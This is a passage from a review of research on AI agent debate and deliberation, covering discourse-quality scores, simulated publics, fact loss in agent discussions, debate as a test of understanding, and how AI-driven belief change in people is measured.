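| Ann and Ben | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ann and Cal | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Ben and Cal | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Average | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1.2 | −0.33 | 0 |

On average, the three disagree about the plans as much as they did before. But their disagreements now reflect what each of them cares about, and the researcher didn't have to decide which plan follows from which consideration. If Ben and Cal had politely accepted Ann's ranking of the plans but kept their own priorities, everyone would have agreed on the plans, but the average gap would have risen to 1.33. The index can therefore detect superficial agreement that would look like success if we only counted agreements.

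It can't detect more thorough imitation. If Ben and Cal had copied Ann's priorities as well as her plans, the gap would be zero. It would also be zero if all three were wrong about how a tram affects air quality.

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) applied the index to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose during the vast majority of them. Building a sense of the group and its norms made the biggest difference. The summary of a talk Niemeyer gave at the Australian National University describes the results as a challenge to the assumption that the exchange of arguments matters most. So even among people, a rise in the index doesn't show that arguments caused it.

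### Deliberating alone

Jang and colleagues tested whether AI agents can stand in for a real public. They gave six models the profiles of 640 invented Koreans and asked the resulting agents to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. The agents were poor stand-ins, since the share choosing a given position differed from the real share by an average of 31 percentage points for GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, and by 23 to 31 points for the others. For example, nearly all of GPT-6-sol's agents preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of Koreans. Profiles with only sex, age, education and region gave about the same error as profiles with detailed life stories.

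Jang and colleagues ran debates between six agents, three on each side of a question. The agents took turns speaking for three rounds and could read everything the others had said. Every agent privately chose a position before the debate and after each round. In a matched control, the *sealed monologue*, the same agents spoke for three rounds, but each could read only its own words.

Agents changed sides in 41% to 50% of cases in the debates, depending on the model, and in 39% to 44% in the monologues. The final number of agents on each side was also nearly the same. For example, when asked whether to put the environment before economic growth, an average of 5.70 of GPT-6-sol's six agents chose the environment after both debates and monologues. For five of the six models, the average difference across all questions was reliably less than half an agent. The exception was Qwen-3.8-flash, whose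 90% interval ran from 0.16 to 0.68 agents.

Most of this movement looks like a return to the model's usual answer. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol rooms ended in similar positions whether all their agents started on one side or the other. Rooms with three agents on each side also gave the rarer view more places than its share in the survey. In one set of rooms, all six agents finished on the same side on three of the questions, so the three who had started on the other side were the only ones who switched.

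Equal averages can hide peer influence in individual rooms, so Jang and colleagues ran the monologues a second time. With GPT-6-sol, the final count in a debate differed from the count in the matching monologue by 0.32 agents more than the two runs of the monologue differed from each other, so the peers had a small influence. The effect was largest on whether to solve environmental problems through stricter enforcement or voluntary effort, the only question on which the agents' opinions had been fairly evenly divided.

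### Good scores without movement

Jang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to score the discussions. GPT-6-sol's debates became more reciprocal, with the share of contributions that responded to a specific earlier point rising from 70% in the first round to 94% in the third. Agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, although an agent has more room to give reasons in three turns than in one.

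The monologues scored at least as well as the debates wherever a comparison was possible. Jang and colleagues also compared debates in which 47% of agents changed sides with debates in which none did. They prevented changes by stating each agent's position in the prompt or having the agent argue for it in an opening turn.

| GPT-6-sol rooms | Justification | Common good | Respect | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
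| 35 debates | 1.95 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| The same agents in monologue | 2.15 | 1.43 | 1.28 | Not defined |
| 10 debates where 47% changed sides | 1.94 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| 30 debates where nobody changed sides | 1.98 | 1.24 | 1.95 | 0.96 |

The rooms where no agent changed its position scored better on every measure except common good. They were also more balanced, with 86% of agents giving reasons for both sides, compared with 61% in the other rooms. Respect may have differed so much because agents with fixed positions tend to acknowledge the other side before disagreeing with it.

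People can come to understand an issue better without changing their position, so a discussion in which nobody changes position may still make progress. The monologues are therefore stronger evidence than this lack of change against reading these scores as signs of learning from others. Agents that gave monologues, without hearing anyone else, justified their positions as well as agents that took part in a debate.

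Small differences between these scores mean little, because the coders often disagreed. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two AI judges reached 0.66 on respect and 0.71 on reciprocity, but only 0.43 on common good and 0.27 on justification. Two of the researchers scored a sample by hand and agreed no more closely on justification (0.19). One gave an average of 1.36 and the other 2.39, while GPT-6-sol gave its own debates 2.75.

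The effect of stating a position was much larger than any of these differences. When agents started from their own survey answers and the prompt didn't mention those answers, 40% to 49% changed sides, depending on the model. Adding the line "You support the … side" in the first round reduced this to between 0% and 15%. Hiding an agent's own contributions from it before its private choice reversed much of this reduction. In a separate test with GPT-6-sol, hiding the agent's own contributions raised the share that changed sides from 0% to 47%, while hiding those of a peer on the same side left it at 0%.

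The agents seem to have kept their positions mainly because they could read what they had already written, as we would expect from Qian's and Kumaran's results. Jang and colleagues can't tell whether the agents were persuading themselves, trying to be consistent or treating the extra line as an instruction. In any case, a developer could make the same agents look open-minded or stubborn by changing one line.

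### A real panel and its imitation

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel's opinions allow a rare comparison between a simulated deliberation and a real one. For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents, each based on the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a person who had answered the first survey. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, and then spent three rounds in debate or monologue. In another condition, the prompt also included the side that each agent's real counterpart had chosen at the start.

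The table gives the share who favoured resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

| | At the start | After the materials | After debate | After monologue | After debate with position stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% | 53.8% |
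| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% | 43.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 52.8% |

Every model's agents ended the ordinary debate with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. The results of monologues were within nine points of those of the debates. Telling each agent the real person's position brought the results closer to the panel's, but mostly because agents took the side they were told to take. The models' knowledge of the outcome did not explain the mismatch. All six could say what the panel had recommended, but giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than two points closer to the panel's result.

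The real discussion lasted three days and included experts, questions and moderators, so the agents had a much more limited version of it. The panel's steady share is also a little misleading, because the proportion of undecided members fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Many members must have formed a view even though the balance between the sides hardly moved.

Jang and colleagues also tested how much the source of an argument matters by showing agents the same argument against their position under different labels. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the label presented the argument as their own last turn and 75% when it had no label, but only 34% when the label attributed it to an expert and 18% when it attributed it to another participant. The 93% figure may overstate how persuasive agents find their own reasoning, because the label implies that they have already changed their minds.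 But in all six models, agents were less likely to switch when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. If agents discount what their peers say, a simulated deliberation can hardly show what people would learn from one another.

The comparison with the panel tests whether agents can imitate a particular public, but not whether either group made epistemic progress. The question about the reactors has no known correct answer, and a group that reached the opposite conclusion could have reasoned better.

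### What the scores were designed to judge

Political scientists designed the Discourse Quality Index to assess deliberation, not to detect learning. Theorists of deliberative democracy, such as Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, hold that citizens owe one another reasons for decisions that bind them all. A parliament that votes without debate, or shouts down the minority, fails in this duty even if it makes the right decision. By this standard, the discussions in which no agent changed its position deserved their high scores, because the agents gave reasons and acknowledged the other side.

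The same standard applies to some uses of AI debate. A public body that uses debating agents to inform citizens should want to know whether the agents treat both sides with respect, which accuracy scores don't measure. Readers may also learn from a two-sided exchange even if the agents learned nothing, though showing this would require testing what readers understood. Jang and colleagues think such debates are more promising for bringing out arguments than for predicting opinion. However, their surveys recorded people's opinions and not their reasons, so they couldn't check whether the agents made the arguments that Koreans would make.

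The quality of a discussion can also be related to accuracy in a particular system. In *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026) had five agents debate what score from 1 to 6 to give a student's essay, and compared the results with experts' scores for 72 essays. They coded ten kinds of argumentative move and recorded which occurred together in each debate. In debates that reached the right score, agents tended to justify their claims by the scoring criteria, elaborate and agree. In the others, they more often proposed scores and challenged one another without referring to the criteria. The two groups of debates differed by 1.19 standard deviations, but Khatri and colleagues had chosen the scale to maximize that difference.

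The researchers then rewrote the prompts to make agents cite the criteria. Turns containing a justification rose from 52 to 225, and correct scores from 20 to 29. This may be a real improvement, but the evidence is weak, since 17 essays went from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong (one-sided p = 0.036, two-sided about 0.07). A sign of good reasoning can also lose its value once developers instruct agents to produce it. Here, the difference in the pattern between correct and incorrect debates fell to 0.01 standard deviations, because the 43 debates that got the score wrong now cited the criteria too.

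### The same answer for different reasons

Agreement on an answer can hide disagreement about why it is right. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give the example of three agents who all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but offer three incompatible accounts of how the drug works. To measure such differences, they split each agent's response into steps and compare the steps of agents who chose the majority answer. The alignment of two steps is

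The value is −1 if a language model trained to spot contradictions gives a probability above 0.7 that the steps conflict. Otherwise, it is the cosine similarity of the steps, which measures closeness in meaning and has a maximum of 1.

Each step is then paired with its best match in the other agent's response. For agents A and B, the score is

½ × (average best match for A's steps + average best match for B's steps),

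which Wang and Yang rescale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose each agent gives two steps, with these alignments:

| | B's first step | B's second step |
|---|---|---|
| A's first step | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A's second step | −1 | 0.7 |

The best matches are 0.9 and 0.7 in both directions, so the score is 0.8, or 0.9 after rescaling. A's second step contradicts B's first, but this doesn't lower the score, because A's second step matches another of B's steps better. Wang and Yang therefore also report a contradiction rate (the share of best-matched pairs that the detector flags) and the average similarity without the contradiction rule.

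Three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B debated roughly 500 questions from each of two medical tests. Some debates used a *grounded* format, in which the agents had to name a medical fact for each claim and say whether they agreed with the others' claims.

| Test and format | Contradiction rate, before and after debate | Similarity, before and after debate | Accuracy of the final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, ordinary | 0.104 → 0.035 | 0.801 → 0.787 | 84.2% |
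| MedQA, grounded | 0.117 → 0.098 | 0.835 → 0.912 | 81.4% |
| MedThink-Bench, ordinary | 0.144 → 0.054 | 0.801 → 0.769 | 41.5% |
| MedThink-Bench, grounded | 0.137 → 0.127 | 0.836 → 0.914 | 39.1% |

After ordinary debates, the agents contradicted one another less, but their reasoning was less alike. Wang and Yang call this the *consistency illusion*. The agents were about as accurate as those who voted without debating (83.8% and 41.5%).

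Of the two results, the fall in contradictions is less certain. After ordinary debate, no two agents gave the same answer on about 15% of questions, and Wang and Yang had to leave these out. If every excluded question had the highest possible contradiction rate, the overall rate would be higher than without debate on both tests. That assumption is extreme, and under a milder one the rate still falls. But the remaining questions were probably easier, which would make the agents look more consistent.

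The fall in similarity is small, and on MedQA the combined alignment score did not differ reliably from that of independent agents. We also can't attribute the fall to the exchange, because there was no comparison group of agents that revised their answers without seeing each other's. The request for a revised answer also didn't repeat the instruction to think step by step, which may have made responses shorter and left fewer steps to match.

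It is also unclear how well the score captures shared reasoning. Three medically trained raters judged 50 pairs of responses, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the score (0.26), perhaps because all the pairs scored fairly high. Pairs of agents that had chosen different answers still scored between 0.83 and 0.95, since they used similar medical vocabulary.

Even a perfect measure of similarity would be hard to interpret. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers with the lowest alignment on each test and classed "complementary reasoning", in which agents take different but compatible routes to an answer, as a severe failure. It accounted for 23 of the 50 cases on MedQA. But two sound, independent arguments for a diagnosis usually support it better than one argument given twice. The grounded format eliminated cases of complementary reasoning and made the agents' reasoning much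 more similar. Its accuracy was 2.4 points lower than that of independent voting, a difference that could be due to chance.

Comparing the agents' reasoning with that of experts is more informative. For MedThink-Bench, doctors listed the steps that a good answer should contain. Independent agents covered 88.8% of these steps and agents that had debated covered 80.2%, although both groups reached the right answer equally often.

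### Facts that nobody repeats

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked such losses from round to round. It used 1,044 news stories and 710 posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5 broke each story or post into short facts and marked those critical to a yes-or-no question about it. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position. The agents wrote opening statements, then revised them over three rounds, with instructions to keep as many of the facts they knew as possible. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts the statements still contained.

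At the level of the group, retention is the share of the original facts that appear in at least one agent's latest statement. This is how many critical facts survived when every agent could read all the others:

| Model | News, round 1 | News, round 2 | News, round 3 | Forum posts, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% | 76.7% |
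| Qwen 3.5 | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% | 78.3% |

Each new prompt contained only the latest statements, so once every agent had dropped a fact, none could recover it. Rewriting alone causes some of this loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their statements about the news without reading anyone else's, the group lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% in discussion. Interaction made the loss much worse, although an agent that must respond to several others in one paragraph also has less room for its own facts.

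Wan and colleagues report even larger losses for individual agents, but these figures are misleading because their measure also falls when an agent learns new facts. For each agent, they divide the number of facts that appear in both its original set and its latest statement by the number that appear in either. An agent that starts with four facts, keeps them all and learns four more from its peers therefore scores 4/8 = 0.5, the same as an agent that starts with four facts, forgets two and learns nothing.

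To measure agreement, they use *stance entropy*,

H = −(p log p + q log q),

where p and q are the shares of agents answering yes and no. With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 for an even split, 0.56 for three against one and 0 when everyone agrees. In GPT-4.1's discussions it fell steadily as the facts disappeared. Wan and colleagues call this combination the *deliberative illusion*, in which agents agree more while the evidence in front of them shrinks.

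Losing facts isn't always bad, because any good summary leaves things out. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate useful compression from harmful loss. They did use GPT-5 to assess whether the facts that survived three rounds would seriously mislead a reader about the original case, and the answer was yes for 58% of the news stories and 65% of the forum posts. This suggests much of the loss was harmful, though it relies on one model's judgement.

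Their evidence that the losses lead to wrong conclusions is weaker. On forum posts where people nearly all agreed and a single model with the full story gave the right answer, discussion led to the wrong verdict 19.2% of the time. But because the single model was right in every case selected, discussion could only match it or do worse. They also found that the group's majority matched the model's direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases, and concluded that discussion pulls agents back to the model's prior opinion. But the model had read the whole background before giving that direct answer, so some of the matches could be groups reaching the conclusion that the full evidence supports.

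Agents can also lose facts without reaching agreement. When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the agents' positions stayed much more diverse, but they still lost about as many of the facts they needed to resolve their disagreement.

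## Does success in argument show understanding?

A debater can win an argument without understanding it. It may have learned which reasons people find convincing, or its opponent may have argued worse. To test understanding, a researcher has to ask for something that winning doesn't require.

### Four tests

Suppose two AI agents debate whether a school should ban phones. One says it should, because exam results rose at a neighbouring school after a ban. The other replies that the neighbouring school also hired more teachers that year. A researcher could then test either agent, or anyone who listened:

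| Task | A good answer in this example | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Say which claim attacks which | The point about teachers attacks the step from "results rose" to "the ban worked", not the results themselves | Rely on cue words such as "but" and "because" |
| Answer a new question that depends on the argument | If a third school hired teachers, banned nothing and improved as much, the case for a ban is weaker | Recall a similar question |
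| State the opposing case | An opponent of the ban makes a case for it that supporters accept as their own | Imitate what supporters usually say |
| Say what would change the verdict | Better results at schools that banned phones and changed nothing else | Name plausible evidence, then ignore it when it arrives |

Stating the opposing case in this way is called an *ideological Turing test*, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Passing it is probably better evidence of understanding in a person than in a language model, because the model's training text contains many arguments by supporters of almost every view. Asking what would change the verdict is more informative if the researcher then supplies that evidence and checks whether the verdict changes.

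Understanding is harder to fake on new questions, but testers need to choose those questions carefully. After the debate about 91, someone might conclude that numbers that look prime usually aren't. That person would correctly say that 119 isn't prime, but for a bad reason, so the test should also include a real prime, such as 113.

### Persuasive debaters and poor analysts

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) compares how well language models persuade with how well they analyse a debate. People argued with a model about topics they chose, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Their opponent was ChatGPT in 10 debates and GPT-4 Turbo in 28. GPT-4 Turbo was given debating rules that limited it to moves such as asking for a reason or pointing out a contradiction, and told it to concede when it ran out of arguments. Another 13 debates were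 between two models.

The participants knew that they were arguing with an AI. Of those who faced the model with rules, 11% said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% for ChatGPT. This comparison is weak evidence, since 11% of 28 is about three people and it is hard to see how ten debates could produce a figure of 3%. The figures for who won are no more reliable, since the share of wins that annotators gave people against ChatGPT is 30% in one place and 50% in another.

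People conceded in 10 of the 28 debates against the model with rules, so most of those who conceded seem to have kept their opinions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports a similar result from a larger experiment, in which 266 people each debated a controversial topic with an opinionated model. Their stated opinions hardly changed, while the model's position moved toward theirs.

Audiences were easier to persuade. De Wynter and Yuan turned the transcripts into audio, with similar male voices for both speakers, so that typing and spelling would not affect the result. Fifteen people listened, in three groups of five.

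| What the group knew | How often listeners said their position had changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 62.0% |
| At least one speaker was an AI | 34.1% |
| Which speakers were AIs | 34.9% |

Suspecting an AI had about the same effect as knowing which speaker it was. Listeners who only suspected an AI also commented more harshly, and some called the AI's arguments lame or repetitive. But with five people in a group, one listener who reported a change after every debate would add 20 points to the group's figure, so the gap may partly reflect who was in each group. The reports are also hard to reconcile with the listeners' ratings of how far they agreed with the topic, which hardly moved in the two groups that knew about the AI.

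These listeners mostly said that the AI's involvement had not affected their choice of winner. De Wynter and Yuan doubt this, because the two groups that knew about the AI agreed only weakly on who had won (a kappa of 0.37). However, five professional annotators with a detailed scoring guide reached only 0.41 on the same question, so the winner of an informal debate may just be hard to pick.

For the comprehension test, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Phi-3.5 analysed the same debates. They extracted the arguments from each turn and scored whether each one gave reasons, whether the reasons were consistent and relevant and supported the conclusion, and whether the speaker had answered counterarguments. They also awarded points for strength and named a winner. The professional annotators did the same, and agreed closely with each other about the arguments (0.86). No model's agreement with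 them averaged more than 0.27, although GPT-4o reached about 0.6 on consistency and relevance. The models often found no reasons where the annotators had found some.

The models' verdicts also often didn't match their own scores. The annotators declared the speaker with the most points the winner 73% of the time, compared with 55% for the models, with DeepSeek as low as 35%. The models chose the second speaker, which was always an AI, as the winner 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the annotators. The models almost never declared a draw, while the annotators did so in 24% of debates.

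This is good evidence that these four models, which now look dated, were poor at analysing debates. It is much weaker evidence that persuasive debaters don't understand what they are saying, because none of the four had taken part in the debates. De Wynter and Yuan kept the two sets of models apart so that no model would favour its own text. Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek also often ignored the required answer format, so some of their apparent misunderstandings may be formatting errors. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators' combined verdict on who won was 0.49, no lower than the annotators' agreement with one another. People also have to learn how to score premises against a guide, and many who argue well would do it badly at first.

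In their 2025 preprint, de Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models "do not understand the dialogue". In the abstract of the version published in 2026, they write that models are unable to show comprehension of such things as argument quality and supporting premises, and this claim fits the evidence better. They also question whether an agent that can keep up a convincing dialogue needs to show that it knows what it is talking about. It may not need to in order to win, but a judge who relies on a debater needs it to recognise when its case has failed, and it can't do that if it has lost track of which premise the case depends on. A more direct test would be to tell a model that one premise in its own speech was false and ask which of its conclusions it would withdraw.

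*Under the Influence* (2026) reports that solving a puzzle, persuading others and watching out for bad advice are distinct skills in language models, and recommends monitoring all three.

### Level with experienced debaters

De Wynter and Yuan's participants were amateurs, whereas *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five people chose the winner of each anonymised debate and scored the speakers from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality.

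Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the human debaters on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality.

The averages don't show that the model caught up by sounding good, because a debater can be clearer than its opponent without winning any debates because of it. Finding out which qualities win debates requires comparing the winner's ratings with the loser's in the same debate. Even then, raters who have just picked a winner may score that side higher on everything.

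The raters' opinions tended to move toward the side they had chosen as the winner, whether model or human, though they may have chosen the side they were already moving toward. None of the 11 scores measures whether a speaker could do more with an argument than deliver it. A debater could earn a high mark for evidence by impressing a rater with a statistic whose relevance it couldn't explain.

Llama 3.1 is also no longer a guide to what models can do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which newer systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. Treating persuasive success as a test of understanding would imply that these systems now understand political issues better than the experts do, which is a good reason to look for another test.

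### Arguing for a view one doesn't hold

Researchers can have a model argue both sides of a question and check whether it argues better for the side it favours. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its view, which left 145. The models debated one another on these questions, each arguing both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

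All four models earned higher Elo ratings when they argued for their prior view. But when a different model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments by the same debater on the same question, it tended to prefer the ones that went against the debater's prior view. It found them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence and attacked the other side more.

Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with human lying, which takes effort and can produce longer and more elaborate stories. They also take the higher ratings as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation for both results is that the four models probably agreed on many of the dilemmas, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably shared their view. It chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. If so, a debater defending its own view was usually defending the judge's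 too, and would have won more often even if it argued no better. The other debater had to defend the less popular side, which takes more evidence and more attacks on the opponent's case.

One could separate the two explanations with questions on which the debaters' own views differ. Two equally skilled models would each defend the same side against the same opponent, but only one of them would hold that view. If that model did better, the advantage would come from the debater and not from the judge.

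Swapping the speaking order can also change the winner without changing how well either debater understands the question. In debates where the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one match-up.

The higher scores for arguments against a model's own view show that models can write such arguments well by GPT-5-chat's standards. Models could still fail an ideological Turing test, because people who hold the opposing view might find the case unfamiliar or think it leaves out their main reason.

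### Counting signs of knowledge

If a speaker doesn't understand a subject, perhaps the text shows it. Bakhshi (2026) proposes measuring whether a text's rhetoric goes beyond its signs of knowledge. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) counts three kinds of marker:

- *Rhetorical devices*, such as a rhetorical question or three parallel phrases in a row.
- *Genuine epistemic markers*, which tie a claim to evidence or limit its strength. An example is "some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair memory".
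- *Performed hesitancy*, which sounds uncertain without saying what the uncertainty is about, as when a writer just calls a question complex.

Let R, G and P be the number of each per sentence. The two main scores are

form-meaning divergence = R × P / (G + 1)

genuine-to-performed ratio = G / (P + 1).

Bakhshi applied them to 225 argumentative texts, 75 from each of three groups. The human texts predate ChatGPT. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest, on topics taken from the experts' essays.

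| Writers | Genuine markers per sentence | Performed markers per sentence | Genuine-to-performed ratio | Form-meaning divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.283 | 0.057 | 0.267 | 0.009 |
| Non-experts | 0.182 | 0.058 | 0.172 | 0.012 |
| Language models | 0.242 | 0.114 | 0.217 | 0.017 |

Performed hesitancy appeared twice as often in the models' writing as in people's. The models also used more groups of three (7.1 per text, against 3.7 for experts) and fewer rhetorical questions (2.3 against 5.6), and spread their rhetorical devices more evenly through the text. Bakhshi expects good writers to concentrate their rhetoric where the argument needs it.

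A ratio above 1 is supposed to mean that genuine markers outweigh performed ones. The experts had about five genuine markers for every performed one, but their average ratio was only 0.267. The formula adds 1 to the denominator, so a text can score above 1 only if it has more than one genuine marker per sentence.

The divergence score does not mainly reflect rhetoric either. Without R, the averages in the table give 0.114/1.242 = 0.092 for the models and 0.057/1.283 = 0.044 for the experts. The models' figure is about 2.1 times the experts', compared with 1.9 times for the full score. The calculation is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that performed hesitancy accounts for the whole difference between models and experts, and that the two groups used about as many rhetorical devices per sentence. Genuine markers have little effect on the score, since doubling them from 0.25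 to 0.5 per sentence lowers it by only a sixth.

The prompt may also explain some of the models' hesitancy. It told them to take a position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human experts wrote for magazines and websites. Bakhshi thinks this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have had the opposite effect. About a quarter of the models' texts ended by leaving the question open, compared with 3% of the experts'.

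Bakhshi used a language model to identify the markers and did not formally check its reliability against human coders. Bakhshi also did not test whether texts with higher divergence are less accurate, or whether their authors know less. The scoring counts a false claim as grounded if it begins with "the data suggest", and counts a true claim toward the divergence if it is phrased as a neat group of three. For now, the scores describe a difference in style between these samples of people and models. A developer could also remove the style by adding a line to the prompt, without improving the model's understanding.

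### What listeners can do afterwards

A debate can also succeed by giving its listeners an understanding that the debaters lack. Changed opinions are poor evidence that listeners have gained such an understanding. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) collected 3,000 human judgements of the plausibility of various common-sense claims. Reasons in favour, written by a language model, raised the average rating, and reasons against lowered it. Readers could have changed their ratings simply by accepting whichever case they were shown.

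Some of de Wynter and Yuan's participants said that the model's follow-up questions made them examine why they held their views. Three of them ended up more confident, especially when the model had failed to beat them. These participants may have come to understand their views better without changing their minds. But people's sense of how well they understand something is unreliable, as Keil's work on helicopters showed, so only a task that tests understanding can show whether theirs improved.

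In their 2026 study of human judges, Carro and colleagues gave listeners such a task by asking some of them about a related claim after the debate. They write that earlier work on debate had not explored the question. Of the listeners asked about a related claim, 58.4% got it right, but they may have been guessing. Before the debate, 50.6% had got the original claim right. The main evidence for transfer is that this group finished within a percentage point of people who judged the same claim before and after the debate. But the interval for that difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the true difference could be large.

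Even a clearer result would not have shown understanding, because of how Carro and colleagues built the questions. Each topic had a true and a false general position, and the debaters had to argue in line with one of them throughout. For example, one false position was that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Someone who learned only that they did exist could work out that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight and not a test flight, without remembering any argument from the debate. The test therefore measures whether people apply a new conclusion to related claims, which is useful to know and takes more than agreeing with the winner.

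A test of understanding would need two comparison groups, one that reads only the conclusion and one that reads a plain explanation as long as the debate. It would also need questions that people who know only the conclusion would answer differently from people who understand the argument. Suppose opponents of the phone ban win, and listeners then hear of a school that banned phones, hired nobody and saw its results rise. Listeners who remember only that bans don't work will dismiss the case. Those who understood the objection about the extra teachers will see that it doesn't apply to this school, and that they now have a better reason to favour a ban than any the debate gave them.

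## How is a change in a person's belief measured, and how far can it be trusted?

Good tests of understanding are hard to write, so most studies of how AI arguments affect people measure belief instead. Participants rate a claim, encounter the arguments, and then rate the claim again. Suppose 200 people rate a claim from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Half of them, chosen at random, then discuss it with an AI that argues against it. The others, the *control group*, talk to an AI about something unrelated.

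| | Average rating before | Average rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the arguments | 70 | 58 | −12 |
| Control group | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| Effect of the arguments | | | −7 |

The people who heard the arguments lowered their ratings by 12 points. But the control group came down by 5 points without hearing any arguments, so only 7 of the 12 points belong to the arguments. Researchers usually get this figure by fitting an equation:

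rating after = a + b × rating before + e × group,

where *group* is 1 for people who heard the arguments and 0 for the control group, and *e* is the effect. If both groups start at the same average, *e* is −7 whatever the value of *b*. The equation is useful when chance gives the groups different starting points. If the first group had started at 72 and fallen to 60, subtraction would still give an effect of 7 points. With *b* at 0.5, the equation gives 6, because people who start higher tend to come down further anyway.

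*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used this design on people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described a theory and the evidence for it, then rated their belief in a one-sentence summary of it. GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while the control group discussed something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second.

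These figures predate a correction. In 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about the paper. Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. The data that Costello and colleagues deposited in September 2026 include 748 people in the first study, down from 774, and 1,346 in the second.

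Other data also support the finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Members of the original team have also reported that talking with an AI reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and reduced conspiracy beliefs among people who thought the AI was human (*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*).

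### Pleasing the researcher and staying consistent

Subtracting the control group's change removes only the influences that both groups share. People who have just spent eight minutes hearing objections to their belief can guess what the researchers hope to find, while the control group has far fewer clues. If participants give the answers they think the researchers want, the result is a *demand effect*.

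Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tried to get participants to give the answers researchers wanted. They repeated five political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people and told a random subset of participants the hypothesis. This did not make the experiments' effects larger, as it should have if those participants wanted to help. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, an extra 25 cents for supporting the hypothesis raised the effect by 14 points in one experiment and about 5 in another. The same offer made no detectable difference among people recruited through a survey company.

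Mummolo and Peterson also worked out a worst case. In one analysis, about 38% of people had correctly guessed an earlier experiment's hypothesis without help. Effects were 6 points larger among them, though this could have been chance. If a wish to please caused the whole difference, it would have inflated the average effect by two or three points.

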